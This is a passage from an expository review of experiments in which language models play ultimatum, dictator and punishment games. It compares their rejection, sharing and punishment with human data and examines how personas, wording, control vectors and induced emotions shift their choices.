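| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 43.2% to 28.6% | +12.8 | +29.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 46.1% to 47.3% | +1.7 | −3.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig take 25 percent as a reasonable minimum for a human responder to accept. The six models' average minimums all differ from that by more than eight percentage points. Four models would accept offers that many people refuse, and the other two would refuse offers that many people accept.

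DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma provide the strongest evidence for human-like rejection. With a $10 pie, the median size in Oosterbeek and colleagues' data, their minimum acceptable offers are 24 and 20 percent. These percentages fall steeply as the pie grows, and human rejection rates also fall. Fehr and Schmidt's formula doesn't predict either decline, because its threshold is a share that doesn't depend on the size of the pie. In dollars, both models' minimums rise with the pie, and DeepSeek-R1's goes from about $2.40 to about $380.

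People have a reason to accept less fair offers when the stakes are high, because refusing $380 means giving up real money. The model's money is imaginary, so a lower threshold for accepting offers at high stakes may only reflect how people write about large sums.

Gemma's 20 percent is also an average of quite different answers. The fitted minimum at $10 is 35 percent when Gemma advises a user who faces a human proposer, and between 11 and 19 percent in the other three pairings. Whether Gemma appears stricter or more lenient than most people therefore depends on which pairings an experimenter tests.

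The larger Llama model is the only one whose minimum acceptable offer rises clearly with stakes, and it does so because of a single pairing. When it plays for itself against another AI, its fitted minimum rises from about 2 percent at $10 to about 53 percent at $10,000. In the other three pairings, it starts at about 7 percent and declines. Nothing in the human data resembles this, and neither self-interest nor a dislike of inequality would produce it.

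The smaller Llama model does nearly the reverse. When it plays for itself against another AI, it becomes willing to accept almost nothing, but it tells users to hold out for half at every stake. When it plays for itself against a human at $10, it rejects offers below about 69 percent. Inequity aversion can't explain that, and a player with the simple spiteful utility would refuse half only if it valued taking a dollar from the other player more than keeping one. With only three billion parameters, the model more likely misunderstood the question or treated it as a request for an opening bid.

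Mistral's average is close to an even split, but its answers vary widely. Araujo and Uhlig's fullest regression, which uses the stakes and the players and lets the effect of stakes differ by pairing, explains only 2 percent of that variation, compared with 94 and 84 percent for the two Llama models. The Llama models are therefore very predictable, but that doesn't make them similar to people or to each other.

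Five of the six models set a lower minimum when advising a user than when playing for themselves, though the difference is very small for GPT-5 mini. The models might be more careful with a user's money than with their own, but the difference could also come from the wording of the prompts. A model playing for itself is asked for the lowest share it "would" accept, while a model advising a user is asked what the user "should" accept. The word "should" invites a recommendation, and the standard recommendation in economics is to take any positive amount.

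Not all language models reject unfair offers the way humans do. Text-davinci-002 predicted human refusals well, and Gemma and DeepSeek-R1 state minimum acceptable offers that look human at one stake and with one opponent. But the two more recent OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, accept nearly every offer under two different sets of instructions. The models that refuse the most are small, and their answers are sometimes hard to interpret.

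The early model completed a story about someone else, while the later ones stated a minimum acceptable offer for a player, so these results don't establish that OpenAI's models became more likely to accept unfair offers after 2022. Giving GPT-5 mini the story about Ms. Huang would show how much of the difference comes from the question. All the models compared here date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger systems of late 2026 could answer differently.

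### Offers of more than half

Araujo and Uhlig also had the models make offers, and some offered more than people do. The average offer was 8 percent for GPT-5 mini, 23 percent for Gemma, 33 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 44 percent for the larger Llama model. Mistral averaged 62 percent and the smaller Llama model 68 percent.

Offers also varied widely around these averages, depending on the setting. The larger Llama model offered another AI about 92 percent of a $10 pie when it played for itself, but its offers dropped by about 72 percentage points on average when it advised a user. When the responder was human, DeepSeek-R1 offered 27 points more and Gemma offered 24 points less. The size of the pie mattered far more than it does for people. The smaller Llama model's fitted offer falls from 83 percent at $10 to 44 percent at $10,000. In Oosterbeek and colleagues' human data, the offered share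 falls by less than six points between the smallest pie and the largest, which is several thousand times bigger.

In the January 2026 version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human feedback may have made some models too polite. They call this the "altruistic" mode. They also report that many of the models' written reasons are about avoiding a refusal. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI to maximize the user's chance of getting something. In the abstract of the revised version, they give this second explanation, writing that the generous offers "actually reflect acceptance risk".

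Fear of rejection can explain a generous offer, but it has trouble explaining one above half. Suppose the proposer thinks the responder's minimum acceptable offer is equally likely to be anything from nothing to the whole pie. An offer of s is then accepted with probability s and, if accepted, leaves the proposer with 1 − s, so the expected payoff is s(1 − s). This is highest at s = 0.5, where it is 25 percent of the pie, and falls to 9 percent at s = 0.9. Even with this very pessimistic view of responders, a proposer who wants money should offer no more than half.

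A proposer who wants only to avoid a refusal would offer more, since each extra dollar makes acceptance a little more likely. That fits Mistral's stated reason and Araujo and Uhlig's calculation of how much the models lose. If a human responder accepts only offers of at least 25 percent, the proposer in a $10 game can earn at most $7.50, and offering $5 gives up a third of that. By this measure, every model gave up a substantial part of its possible earnings in at least some settings.

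GPT-5 mini lost money for the opposite reason. Its offers were often too low for a human with a 25 percent minimum, so it forfeited about 60 percent of the attainable payoff when playing for itself against a human, and about 92 percent when advising a user. Its stated logic was that a rational responder accepts any positive amount. That logic describes GPT-5 mini's own play as a responder very well, but human responders don't behave that way. (The calculation treats every person as having the same minimum, so it makes offers of 20 percent look worse than they would be in practice.)

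The larger Llama model's offers are harder to explain as attempts to avoid refusal. With $10 at stake, it offers another AI about 92 percent, but as the responder it would accept about 2 percent from another AI. If it makes high offers to avoid refusal, it must predict that the other AI will demand far more than it would itself. Araujo and Uhlig warn that a model's written reasons don't reliably show how it arrived at a number, so those reasons alone can't establish whether it was trying to avoid refusal.

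Dictator games could help separate fairness from the risk of refusal as explanations for generous offers, because the other player can't refuse. *Social preferences across different populations* describes a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which people offered significantly more when the other side could refuse, so fairness alone didn't explain their offers. If the risk of refusal explains Mistral's generosity, Mistral should also offer less when the other player can't refuse. That risk can't fully explain GPT-4o's generosity, since Wang and colleagues found that it gave half of its money as a dictator.

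### Refusing on someone else's behalf

A model that advises users or bargains for them could cost them money by refusing an offer, and people might object to a machine doing so. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* tested whether they do in October 2025, with 1,505 adults from a representative US sample. Participants rated how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each offer from 0 to 10. In one group the responder was a person, and in another a person had handed the decision to a language model.

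Participants earned a bonus if their rating of a randomly chosen offer matched the most common rating in their group. This gave them a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate instead of their own opinion. The researchers found no significant difference overall (p = 0.171), although they had expected people to be less willing to let a model refuse.

The ratings differed slightly in the expected direction. On a scale from −1 to 1, participants rated a model's refusal about 0.1 lower than a person's when the offer was 0, and 0.09 lower when it was 2. Neither difference was significant after correcting for eleven comparisons. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small objection to machines refusing very low offers.

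A third group rated how appropriate it was for a person to refuse a model's offer. They considered this more appropriate than refusing a human's offer. The difference came mainly from generous offers of 6 to 10, for which they rated refusing the model 0.12 to 0.17 higher. For offers below 5, there was no significant difference.

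## How emotion, persona and wording change rejection

Most of the minimum acceptable offers above came from models with no assigned character or mood. Other researchers vary one thing at a time, such as the personality in the prompt, the description of the game or the numbers inside the model, and measure how much rejection or sharing changes.

If a model's choices change a lot with the prompt, it may have no settled preference about fairness and may play whatever role the prompt implies. Even an incidental change of wording could then change its choice. Alternatively, the model may have a default preference that a strong enough instruction can override, in which case weak cues should make little difference.

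### Dark personalities

In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested 17 open models of up to 20 billion parameters. Prompts gave the models a personality at one of five levels based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how readily someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. The level 1 prompt describes someone who rarely harms others and puts fairness ahead of personal gain. The level 5 prompt describes someone who pursues their own interests ruthlessly and may enjoy other people's suffering. As proposer, the model had €40 and chose between splitting it evenly and keeping €32. As responder, it accepted or rejected an offer of €8.

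The proposers offered an even split 91 percent of the time at level 1 and 17 percent at level 5. In a human study with the same game, the rate fell from 90 percent among people with the lowest scores to 34 percent among those with the highest, so the models' drop was about a third larger. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 always split evenly at levels 1 and 2 and never did at levels 3 to 5, a more abrupt change than people show.

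The responders showed no such trend. On average, they rejected the €8 offer 31 percent of the time at level 1, 8 percent at level 3 and 25 percent at level 5. Their overall acceptance rate was 80 percent, close to the human rate of 81 percent, but the models varied widely. Five of the 17 always accepted, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only 20 percent of the time. Personality level explained 37 percent of the variance in proposers' choices but 4 percent in responders' choices, where differences between models explained 42 percent.

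The responders' written justifications did follow the personality. At the darker levels, they wrote much less about fairness and more about personal gain. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompt affected the models' reasoning, but defaults from training constrained their choices. That would support the idea that the models prefer to accept by default.

However, the descriptions give a responder reasons both to accept and to reject. A selfish person would take the €8, but someone who enjoys others' losses might give it up to cost the proposer €32. They would do so if they valued each euro the proposer lost at more than a quarter of a euro. Only the level 5 description mentions enjoying suffering, and rejections are more common at that level than at level 3. GPT-5.1 accepted at every level, but it could still have been following the descriptions, since a kind person may accept to avoid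 hurting the proposer and a selfish one accepts for the money.

The researchers also tested five of the models with new descriptions that spelled out what each personality meant for a responder. A level 1 person felt compelled to respond to unfair treatment even at a cost, while a level 5 person considered €8 objectively better than nothing. The average correlation between personality level and acceptance went from −0.29 to +0.46. Rejection is therefore easy to change when the prompt nearly names the choice. But all five models ended up further from the human acceptance rate. The new level 5 description also left out the pleasure in suffering, so it didn't test cruelty.

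The trend can be clearly compared with the human one only for proposers, because Ferraz and colleagues describe human responders inconsistently. They write in their introduction that people with darker personalities accept more unfair offers, but in their results that these people accept fewer.

### Greedy and selfless instructions

Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless. Six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, played 2,700 games with $10 at stake. Unlike in the usual ultimatum game, the proposer could make another offer after a rejection, and both players got nothing only if they failed to agree within five rounds. The responder could therefore bargain by rejecting an early offer, without having to give up any money.

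Two fair players always reached an agreement. Greedy proposers described their opening proposal as greedy in 896 of 899 games, but ended up with only 60 to 64 percent of the money on average. The researchers had expected a greedy person to get at least 70 percent. They suspect that training models to be cooperative made them less greedy than instructed, which would again suggest a default preference.

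Bargaining could also explain the shortfall. The researchers' 70 percent benchmark was for an opening proposal, while 60 to 64 percent is what proposers kept at the end, after responders had a chance to hold out for more. The benchmark is also a rule of thumb based on earlier research, so it doesn't show how much greedy people keep under these rules.

Yadav and colleagues later ran ten games per condition with newer models. When both players were greedy, GPT-5.2 kept 47 to 48 percent as proposer. A greedy Claude Opus 4.8 kept half when the responder was fair or greedy, but 89 to 90 percent when the responder was selfless. The word "greedy" could therefore override any preference Claude had for equal splits, at least when the responder was selfless.

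The researchers also varied how the models reasoned. Some were told to think step by step, and others to use theory of mind, which means working out what someone believes, wants and intends. They applied it to themselves, the other player or both. Proposers who reasoned about the other player came about 16 cents closer to the benchmarks than those who thought step by step. Proposers with no reasoning instructions came 14 cents closer than the step-by-step group, so reasoning about the other player was only about 2 cents better than having no instructions.

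Theory of mind appeared to help responders more. When they reasoned about both players, the offers they accepted were about 25 cents closer to the benchmarks than with step-by-step thinking, and without any reasoning instructions they were 26 cents further away. But most of the effects of reasoning disappeared once the researchers allowed for moves in the same game being related. The effects of telling a player to be greedy or selfless mostly remained. (In October 2026, the researchers also corrected an error that had made greedy proposers seem closer to human behavior when they made offers that weren't greedy.)

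### Advising, playing and trading currency

Telling a model to be greedy is a fairly direct instruction about what to do. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) made smaller changes to the wording in *What Do LLMs Want?*. They used a form of the dictator game in which the other player can refuse, but the proposer then keeps the whole pot. Their results are about sharing, so they bear only indirectly on rejection.

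The researchers described the game in three ways. In one version, the model advised a person called Player A. In another, it took the role of Player A, and in the third, they addressed it directly about a pot to divide "between us". The table shows the average share offered, calculated from their regressions, when the model did not have to explain its answer.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Addressed directly |
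|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

Llama 4 Scout and the two Mistral Small models fit the idea that a model plays whatever role the prompt implies. As advisers they recommend giving almost nothing, which makes sense because an adviser's job is to help the client, but as players they give nearly half. It is harder to explain by role why Mistral Small 3.1 gives 44 percent as Player A but only 16 percent when addressed directly. Gemma, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 better fit the idea that each model has a default gift. Gemma consistently gives nothing, and the other two give about half. The size of the pot made almost no difference for any of the models.

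Detailed personas had little effect on most models. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans, each with an age, job, education and short biography. Differences between personas explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma's offers, but less than 6 percent for each of the six other models. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant named Kathleen, still offered 45 percent and justified it in an accountant's language. This looks like a default offer, but the test is fairly weak because a person's job and home town are poor predictors of how much they would give a stranger. Even a model that played the persona well might ignore those details when choosing an offer.

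Changing the subject of the task had a much stronger effect. In one version, a trader holds $100,000 in foreign currency and can offer it to a buyer at a discount. The trader gets the price minus the discount if the buyer accepts, and the full price on the market if the buyer refuses. The trader's payoffs match those in the original game, and the trader's best choice is again to give nothing away. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount, and other models' discounts also moved toward zero.

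The models may still prefer fairness despite this result. A person who shares a windfall with a stranger may see no reason to give a bank a discount. Cook and colleagues note that people also become less generous as their social distance from the recipient grows, and the reworded prompts increased that distance.

The disguise may also have stopped the models from recognizing a famous experiment. In the undisguised game, Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent by citing game theory, "where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". That is true of the ultimatum game, but it's irrelevant here because the proposer loses nothing if the other player refuses. Phi 4 seems to have recalled the usual answer to a similar game. Cook and colleagues saw fewer signs of such recall in the models' reasoning about the currency version.

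### Are models more averse to inequality than people?

Cook and colleagues also used Fehr and Schmidt's formula to estimate how much each model dislikes being ahead and being behind. They added random noise, so that a model usually makes the offer with the highest utility but sometimes makes another. For Phi 4, the estimated weights are about 1.5 for being ahead (β) and 1.8 for being behind (α), while the human averages they cite are between 0.4 and 0.5. They conclude that nearly all the models dislike inequality more than people usually do.

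The offers don't provide enough information for this comparison. With λ as the amount of noise, the pattern of offers depends on only two numbers:

- (2β − 1)/λ, which determines how quickly offers become rarer below half
- (1 + 2α)/λ, which determines how quickly they become rarer above half

Two numbers can't determine the three unknowns β, α and λ. For Phi 4, the two numbers are about 6 and 15. The researchers' estimates (β = 1.48, α = 1.82 and λ = 0.31) produce those values, but so do β = 0.81, α = 0.24 and λ = 0.10, which also predict the same offers. In the second set, the weight on being behind is below the human average.

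The offers show that models that usually give about half have a β above 0.5. They provide little evidence about α, the weight that matters for rejection, because a dictator gets less than the recipient only by giving away more than half, and few models do that often.

### How a control vector works

Prompts change what a model reads. Researchers with access to an open model can also change what happens inside it while it reads and answers. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A control vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to push the model's answers in a chosen direction. Cook and colleagues made theirs as follows:

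1. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words. One prompt called the model "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other called it "a fair and equitable agent". Both continued with the same currency problem.
2. They ran the model on both prompts and recorded the activations at each layer.
3. They subtracted the activations for the fair prompt from those for the self-interested prompt. Whatever the prompts had in common largely cancels out, and the remainder is a direction from fairness to self-interest. They used many pairs with different wordings so that the direction wouldn't depend on one phrase.
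4. They gave the model a new prompt and added a multiple of this difference to its activations as it worked. A positive multiple pushes toward self-interest, a negative one pushes toward fairness, and zero leaves the model unchanged.

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) for the self-interested prompt and (2, 1, 4) for the fair one. The control vector would be (0, 4, −3). If a new prompt produced (1, 3, 3), adding half the vector would change the activations to (1, 5, 1.5), and subtracting half would change them to (1, 1, 4.5). The next layer would use the altered activations. The model's trained weights stay the same, so removing the vector restores its usual behavior.

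The researchers built the vectors from the currency problem, but the vectors also changed offers in the ordinary dictator game. Strong positive values moved offers toward zero, and negative values moved them toward half. Even Gemma, which gave nothing under all three descriptions, made more equal offers when the researchers applied the vectors strongly enough. Something inside these models therefore affects sharing in both a currency trade and a gift, which is hard to explain if each wording produces its own unrelated answer.

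Zhang and colleagues found that a vector they built from the dictator game also affects rejection. In the ultimatum game, adding the vector shifted both proposers and responders toward fairness, and subtracting it shifted them away from it. The vector also worked in a trust game, where an investor risks money on a partner who may return some of it. Investors put in an average of 16.4 percent of their money without the vector, 43.2 percent with it added and 2.8 percent with it subtracted.

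Control vectors don't always work this well. In *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), an altruism vector raised the average gift in a $100 dictator game from $15 to as much as $55. Subtracting the vector had a weaker effect, and subtracting a lot of it raised offers in both the dictator and ultimatum games when it was meant to lower them. At high strengths in either direction, the model sometimes wrote one thing and chose another, or switched between English and Chinese. Inequity aversion also doesn't explain a gift of $55, since a player who dislikes inequality has no reason to give away more than half.

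These experiments can't settle whether the models have a default preference or just play roles. Cook and colleagues built their vector by telling the model to be two different kinds of agent, so adding it may be like giving one of those instructions very forcefully. A model with no preferences of its own could still have an internal direction for playing a fair person, and that direction could apply to many games.

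### Sadness and disgust

*Sparks of Rationality* compares prompting and internal steering as ways to induce emotions in the same models. Experiments with people had found that sad responders reject unfair offers more often than happy or neutral ones, and that disgust also increases rejection. The researchers tested small and mid-sized open models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families on 47 unfair offers, from pots of $5 to $15. The offers used neutral wording, so any emotion had to come from the prompting or steering.

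In the prompted version, the researchers asked the model to pretend to feel an emotion and included examples of emotional writing. In the other version, they added a vector to the model's activations. To make the vector, they used texts labeled by emotion and found the direction that separates, for example, sad texts from neutral ones.

Most of the models rejected more unfair offers when the researchers induced sadness or disgust. The clearest exception was the version of OLMo 3 7B without reasoning training, which showed weaker effects or effects in the opposite direction. The researchers compared only the direction of these effects with human results, not the size, and they warn that a larger shift isn't necessarily more human. In a separate gambling task, for example, prompting Qwen3-4B to feel even mild fear made it refuse nearly every gamble, while injecting a fear vector made it more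 cautious but still sensitive to the odds.

The models' reasoning also differed between the two methods. In one task, Qwen3-8B chose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. With a fear prompt, it explicitly role-played, first noting that the user wanted it to pretend to be a frightened human and then working out what such a person would choose. With an injected fear vector, it wrote that it was shaking, and it lost track of the question. The vector changed its behavior without any instruction to play a part, although the researchers had made the vector from human-written text.

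Sadness also made the reasoning models give more in the dictator game. Together with their more frequent refusal of unfair offers, this suggests that sadness made them more averse to inequality rather than more spiteful.

Psychologists have reported both effects in people, however, so the models may have learned about them from text. The researchers raise this possibility for the ultimatum game, which is so widely studied that the training data probably include summaries of how emotions affect it. Their other results are consistent with this. The emotion effects were less stable in tasks based on short stories, which the researchers had altered to make them harder to recognize, though they think the stories were also more open to interpretation. When the models judged how much public assistance people should get, anger often made them more generous, the opposite of its effect on people.

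Recall and role-play could easily both contribute to the effect. A model trained on text reporting that sad people reject unfair offers can use that fact when asked to act sad. Disguising the ultimatum game, as Cook and colleagues disguised the dictator game, would make the published results harder to recall. If sadness still increased rejection, knowledge of those experiments would be a less likely explanation.

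## Paying to punish a wrongdoer

Several models accept almost any offer in an ultimatum game, yet readily pay to punish when a game lets them buy punishment separately. In studies that compared models directly with people, the models paid to punish much more often.

### How often people pay

Most people who have cooperated will pay to punish someone who cheated them, even when the game lasts only one round. In Falk and colleagues' experiment, 60 to 69 percent did so.

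Fewer people pay when the victim is someone else. In *Politeness and Compassion Differentially Predict Adherence to Fairness Norms*, 170 people could spend part of a small endowment to punish a dictator. If the dictator gave the recipient nothing, 51 percent punished, and the average participant spent a fifth of the endowment. If the dictator gave half, 14 percent punished. When participants could pay to compensate the recipient instead, up to 70 percent did. None of the model experiments described below offered that option, so they don't test whether a model would rather help a victim than hurt a wrongdoer.

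*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* compares punishment by victims and by observers in a game where one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to send back. People were less likely to punish as observers than as victims, and they spent less. They also punished less when the punishment was hidden from the person punished than when it was open. But even hidden punishment was more common after an unfair return than after a fair one, which suggests that some people wanted retribution and not only deterrence.

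These rates depend on the price of punishment, which matters when comparing studies. According to *Enforcement of Fairness Norms by Punishment*, experimenters usually let observers pay 1 unit to remove 3 from the wrongdoer. Of the three model studies below, one uses this 1-to-3 ratio, another uses 1 to 5, and the third varies the price from nothing to about half the damage.

### Wiping out a player who kept 16 of 30

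*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, with 1,159 Chinese-speaking adults and 4,068 model agents. In each round, one player divides 30 points with another player, who has no say. The participant watches, gets 10 points, and then either accepts the split or pays to cut the divider's earnings to zero, which leaves the recipient's share unchanged.

The main experiment used six splits, from 15:15 to 20:10, and ten prices, from 0 to 9 points. Each of the 1,017 participants played all 60 combinations in random order. The researchers told them that every round involved a new pair of players, so punishing someone couldn't improve how that player treated them later.

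The agents ran on GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played 1,017 roles, each based on a human participant. The persona prompt gave that person's age, gender and scores on five psychological measures, including sensitivity to injustice.

People punished in 35 percent of rounds, o3-mini in 68 percent, DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent, DeepSeek-V3 in 82 percent and GPT-3.5 in 86 percent. A player who punished every unequal split and no equal ones would punish in 83 percent of rounds, since five of the six splits are unequal.

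The table shows how often each group punished three of the splits when punishment was free and when it cost 6 of the observer's 10 points. The percentages come from the researchers' regression, which has a separate term for each combination of split and price.

| Player | 15:15, free | 15:15, costs 6 | 16:14, free | 16:14, costs 6 | 20:10, free | 20:10, costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 8% | 39% | 10% | 84% | 50% |
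| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 52% | 70% | 85% | 99% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 0% | 99% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 0% | 99% | 48% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 9% | 98% | 86% | 99% | 94% |

People punished more as the split became more unequal, but the models mostly jumped from little or no punishment at 15:15 to near-constant punishment at 16:14, where the divider keeps only one point more than half. DeepSeek-V3 fits this pattern almost perfectly, while o3-mini fits it only when punishment is cheap.

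GPT-3.5 doesn't fit the pattern, because it often punished equal splits too. It punished 15:15 splits 42 percent of the time when punishment was free, 83 percent when it cost 4 points and 35 percent when it cost 5. No plausible preference would produce those rates, so the model probably didn't interpret the price correctly.

One sentence in the models' prompt may have encouraged the jump at 16:14. The prompt said that giving exactly 15 may indicate a fair distribution, then added, "Other allocations are not absolutely fair." A model trained to follow instructions could easily turn that into a rule to punish everything except 15:15. The researchers describe the prompt as analogous to the instructions that people saw on screen, so people may have read something similar without adopting such a strict rule. Running the models again without that sentence would show how much it contributes to the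 jump.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models weighed cost less than people did. That is clearest for DeepSeek-V3, which punished a 20:10 split every time at either price in the table, while people's rate fell by about 35 percentage points. To measure this across all the rounds, the researchers trained a program to predict each choice from the split, the price and the participant's reported emotions. Price accounted for about 31 percent of the program's predictions for people, 27 percent for o3-mini, 21 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 11 percent for DeepSeek-V3. (It accounted for 28 percent for GPT-3.5, but in the wrong direction.)

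The case is weaker for the reasoning models. At a 16:14 split, a price of 6 points cut o3-mini's punishment rate by 51 percentage points and people's by 29. The main regression, which uses odds instead of percentages, found that at an average level of unfairness, a higher price reduced punishment slightly more for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 than for people. Both models were so likely to punish when it was free that they often still punished most of the time, even after reacting strongly to a price.

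People also reacted to very small amounts of money. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so 6 points came to less than one US cent. The models' prompt gave the same numbers in dollars. If the models had treated those dollars as real, they should have been more careful with them than people were with their points.

### What the motive could be

Simple spite can't explain how o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 played. A player who puts any negative weight on other people's money would always take the chance to destroy 15 points for free, and these two models almost never did. People destroyed the points 20 percent of the time. That might be spite, but some people may have wanted to close the gap between the observer's 10 points and the divider's 15.

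Inequity aversion doesn't explain the costly punishment of 16:14 splits either. An observer with 10 points is 6 behind the divider and 4 behind the recipient, a total of 10. After paying 6 to punish, the observer has 4 points, the divider has none and the recipient still has 14, so the observer is 10 behind the recipient and 4 ahead of the divider. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the total amount behind hasn't changed, the amount ahead has gone up, and the observer has lost 6 points. An inequity-averse observer would never pay, but DeepSeek-V3 paid 94 percent of the time.

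The punishment also widens the gap between the other two players' payoffs from 2 points to 14. The models therefore seem to have followed a rule about unfair conduct rather than a goal of equal payoffs.

Observers could only accept the split or take everything, so a model could not choose a smaller fine, such as two points. Taking all 16 points from someone who kept one more than half therefore may not show what Taylor calls punitiveness.

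### Reporting an emotion before choosing

Experiments with people have linked this kind of punishment to anger at unfairness, so Liu and colleagues asked people and models to report their emotions twice in each round, after seeing the split and after choosing. Both rated how pleasant and how intense the feeling was on scales from −100 to 100, people by clicking on a grid and models by writing the numbers.

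Among unequal splits, more unpleasant feelings were associated with more punishment, even after the researchers accounted for the price of punishing. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.19 for people and −0.10 for GPT-3.5. Reported mood also improved more after punishing than after accepting, for people and for every model except GPT-3.5.

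A correlation doesn't show that the emotion affected the choice, so the researchers ran a second study without the emotion questions. The models punished less in this study. The questions increased punishment more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people, and about as much in o3-mini as in people.

In the human part of this study, 76 adults made five choices without reporting their emotions, then ten while reporting them, then five more without. They punished more while reporting their emotions than before, and the increase partly carried over to the last five choices. The effects were fairly small, at 0.29 and 0.23 standard deviations.

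People might have punished more because they had to stop and click on a grid, or because they had got used to the game. As a check, another 66 adults spent the middle stage solving simple arithmetic problems, such as X = 10 + 40 and Y = 15 + 35, and clicking on the answer on the same kind of grid. How much they punished didn't change significantly between stages. This is good evidence that the emotional content of the question mattered, rather than the clicking or the practice.

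A direct comparison of the two groups also favored the emotion questions (p = 0.0004), but the test overstates the certainty of this result. It has 1,418 degrees of freedom, so the researchers treated about 1,420 choices as independent even though they came from only 142 people.

The models didn't do the arithmetic task. When asked about emotions, a model wrote two numbers about its feelings before giving its choice; otherwise it gave only its choice. A strongly negative number makes punishment a more natural continuation, but writing any two numbers first might also have changed the choice. Giving models the arithmetic task as a control would have been easy and would have distinguished between these explanations.

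The prompt also included a sample reply, which showed an unpleasant feeling of −33, a choice to punish, and then a pleasant feeling of 24. The researchers report the same pattern of anger and relief for most of the models. The sample can't fully explain why the emotion questions raised punishment, since the version without those questions also used punishment as its example. But it may have increased punishment in both versions and influenced the emotions that models reported.

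The experiment shows that asking models about emotion changes what they choose. Liu and colleagues argue that the experiment rules out the possibility that the models merely inherited the link between emotion and punishment from their training text. But a model trained on many stories in which angry people punish wrongdoers could also choose differently when asked about emotion, whether or not its answers describe anything it feels.

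### Punishing for a stranger

Li and Shirado compared five pairs of models, with and without reasoning, in six games, and didn't ask about emotions or assign personas. Their versions of the ultimatum and punishment games appear earlier, as does the dictator game. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players each start with 100 points and decide whether to give them all to the other, and the experimenters double whatever they give. In their public goods game, four players each contribute all or none of their 100 points, and the experimenters double the total and divide it equally.

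The table gives the average dictator gift and minimum acceptable offer, in points out of 100. The other columns show in how many of 100 trials the model cooperated or punished.

| Model | Dictator gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Minimum offer | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6 | 95 | 96 | 10.0 | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0 | 16 | 20 | 6.8 | 4 | 59 |
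| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3 | 96 | 100 | 9.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 29.7 | 3 | 2 | 7.6 | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8 | 3 | 23 | 10.0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6 | 0 | 0 | 21.9 | 79 | 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 100 | 99 | 20.1 | 92 | 97 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 32.1 | 96 | 93 | 22.1 | 74 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 50.0 | 100 | 64 | 27.5 | 96 | 100 |
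| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 21.2 | 57 | 59 |

All ten models punished at least as often on a stranger's behalf as on their own, whereas people punish more often on their own behalf. The difference was largest for GPT-4o, which punished in 13 trials when a partner had given it nothing and in 98 trials when someone had taken from a stranger.

The payoffs can't account for GPT-4o's behavior. In both games, the model can pay 6 points to remove 30, so a player with the simple spiteful utility would either pay in both or in neither. In the second-party game, paying narrows the gap to the partner from 150 points to 126. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, that is worth 24α, so a player who declines has an α below 0.25. Such a player would pay in the third-party game only if β were above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. (GPT-4o's average minimum offer of 10 points also implies a low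 α, of about 0.125.)

GPT-4o's choices look more like enforcement of a rule against taking other people's property than like revenge, which would make the model punish more for itself than for a stranger. Much of the gap could arise because the two prompts describe different kinds of wrong. In the second-party game, the partner "didn't give" points, while in the third-party game, Participant B "took" them. Testing a version in which the partner takes points from the model would show whether GPT-4o punishes less because it is the victim or because the partner failed to give.

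Gemini 2.0 Flash punished its partner in all 100 trials, but would accept an ultimatum offer of about 9 points. A responder who refuses an offer of 10 gives up 10 points and takes 90 from the proposer, so each point given up does nearly twice as much damage as in the punishment games. Gemini was therefore more willing to punish where punishment was less efficient. The model may treat keeping most of a windfall as less wrong than failing to return a gift, or the word "remove" may make it clearer that the option is a punishment. In either case, a model's minimum acceptable offer is a poor guide to how readily it will punish.

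In Falk and colleagues' experiment, when spending one token removed only one token from the person punished, nearly all the people who punished had cooperated themselves. The DeepSeek models punished often but almost never cooperated. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma or the public goods game, but in 79 trials it punished a partner for not giving. The prompt stated that the model had just given 50 points itself, though it might well not have chosen to.

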